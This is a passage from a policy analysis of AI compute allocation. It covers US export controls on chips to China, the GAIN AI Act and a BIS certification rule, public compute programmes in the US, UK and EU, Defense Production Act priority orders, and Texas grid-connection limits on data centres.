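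American chip companies also say they need foreign sales to pay for research. SIA (2024), the industry's US trade association, told BIS that overseas markets provided over 80 per cent of US semiconductor sales. That figure covers every kind of chip. The argument is weaker during a shortage, when Nvidia can sell other customers the chips that China can't buy, and will become stronger if supply catches up with demand.

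Huang's argument is about the long run, so Huawei's low output in 2026 doesn't refute it. But China was spending heavily on its own chips before the controls began, and would have had strong reasons to continue even if Nvidia had been free to sell there. The controls may speed up this effort without having caused it.

Other critics worry about the effect on third countries. Analysts quoted by the Straits Times expect restrictions on compute to slow the spread of AI and think China might retaliate. They also say the November rule was rushed and contains drafting errors. But the rule formally repealed and replaced a broader plan, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set compute quotas country by country. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and SIA (2025) objected that it covered mainstream products regardless of how buyers used them.

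Renting may also be the safer way to let China use American chips. An operator can cut off a tenant who breaks the rules but has no control over a chip in Shanghai. A government that licenses H200 sales to China can't easily explain why renting out the same chips in Malaysia is more dangerous, unless it expects to refuse most licences or monitor buyers very closely.

### First call for American buyers

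The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries under an arms embargo. The Senate added it to the annual defence bill in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final version that December. Nvidia had opposed the act, saying the company never kept American customers waiting in order to serve others.

BIS adopted a similar idea a month later. Under the January rule, an exporter must certify that its sales to China won't delay any US order or divert factory capacity from chips for US customers. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers a chance to claim particular chips, while the January rule relies on the exporter's certification and on BIS to check it.

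The promise not to delay US orders is weaker because "delay" allows for normal lead times. If US customers normally wait nine months, an exporter could fill Chinese orders as long as the wait stayed at nine months, even if the wait would have dropped to six without those orders. The rule's summary also mentions factory capacity but not high-bandwidth memory, which H200s need and which was scarce in 2026.

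A law giving American companies first call on chips would mainly help the largest American buyers. Chip companies sell much of their output to hyperscalers, which then decide whether a startup gets any of it. The law could put American companies ahead of Chinese ones without moving a small developer up Amazon's waiting list.

### Public compute

Governments also provide compute to people who can't afford to rent it, but on a much smaller scale than frontier labs.

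| Programme | Who can apply | How it allocates time | Route for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource pilot | US-based researchers and educators | Reviews proposals and matches them to available systems | Its first call, in 2024, was for safe and trustworthy AI |
| UK AI Research Resource | UK researchers and some companies | Separate calls with their own criteria | The government's AI Security Institute has priority access |
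| EuroHPC AI Factories | European startups and other businesses; researchers through separate calls | Small requests first come, first served; expert review for the largest | None among the three main routes for business |

The American pilot combines time on government supercomputers with cloud credits and other contributions from companies, so its capacity depends partly on what those companies choose to give.

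Britain's largest machine for the programme, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equivalent to an H100. That is 0.3 per cent of OpenAI's estimated compute at the end of 2025. Jupiter, a European supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 similar chips, or 1.4 per cent, but AI companies must share it with climate scientists, physicists and many others.

When the AI Factories opened to businesses in 2025, they offered compute through three routes: up to 5,000 GPU-hours, up to 50,000, and more than 50,000. With 50,000 GPU-hours, a startup could use 64 GPUs for about a month, enough to adapt an existing model or train a small one. OpenAI's fleet could supply the same number of GPU-hours in under two minutes.

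These programmes are still valuable for safety research that doesn't need a frontier model. Outside researchers can publish results that a lab might prefer to withhold, and they don't lose their chips when a product becomes popular. But the programmes can't replace the compute inside labs. If safety work receives about 4 per cent of Anthropic's compute, as its disclosures suggest, that share of its fleet at the end of 2025 was almost nine times the size of Isambard-AI.

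If the AI Security Institute has priority on Isambard-AI, university teams may have to wait while it runs urgent tests. This is easier to justify for testing a new model before its release than for routine research, so the institute would need a rule for what counts as urgent, as a lab does.

### Putting government orders first

The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept certain orders and fill them before others. It covers both goods and services, so the government could in principle demand chips and time in a data centre. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

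The Defense Production Act is best known in AI for its use in 2023, when the Biden administration invoked it to make developers report on their largest training runs and computing clusters. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. No emergency order taking compute from a commercial lab is publicly known. However, the Pentagon routinely attaches priority ratings to its contracts, and some of these ratings may have moved military purchases of AI hardware ahead of civilian ones.

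A large priority order would benefit the government and its contractors but delay the customers next in the queue. Those customers' contracts would offer little protection, because the Act shields a supplier from damages if complying makes it deliver late. A lab with a contract for 50,000 chips could therefore lose months of training without compensation.

### Limits on grid connection

Governments can also restrict compute by limiting the electricity it needs. In 2025 Texas passed a law that lets its grid operator cut power to large new users, including data centres, in an emergency. The state's pause on grid connections in August 2026 affects data centres before they open.

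A pause favours companies that are already connected to the grid. Their chips keep running, and they can charge more for them if competitors' sites are late. It hurts developers that have bought chips or signed leases for buildings still waiting for power. Companies that can generate their own electricity on site also have an advantage, and they tend to be the richest.

A pause that delayed one gigawatt of AI computing capacity by six months would mean losing about 4 billion H100-equivalent hours, ten times the highest estimate for GPT-4.5's training run. This assumes roughly 920,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, the ratio OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

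The loss would be much smaller if the owner could install the chips elsewhere. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, told The Business Times that American cloud companies facing restrictions at home might build in Malaysia instead. The November rule makes this easier for them than for their local competitors. But Trump has talked about restricting American companies' data centres abroad, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A company that can't connect to the grid in Texas or build in Johor would have to store its chips or sell them to someone with the electricity to run them.
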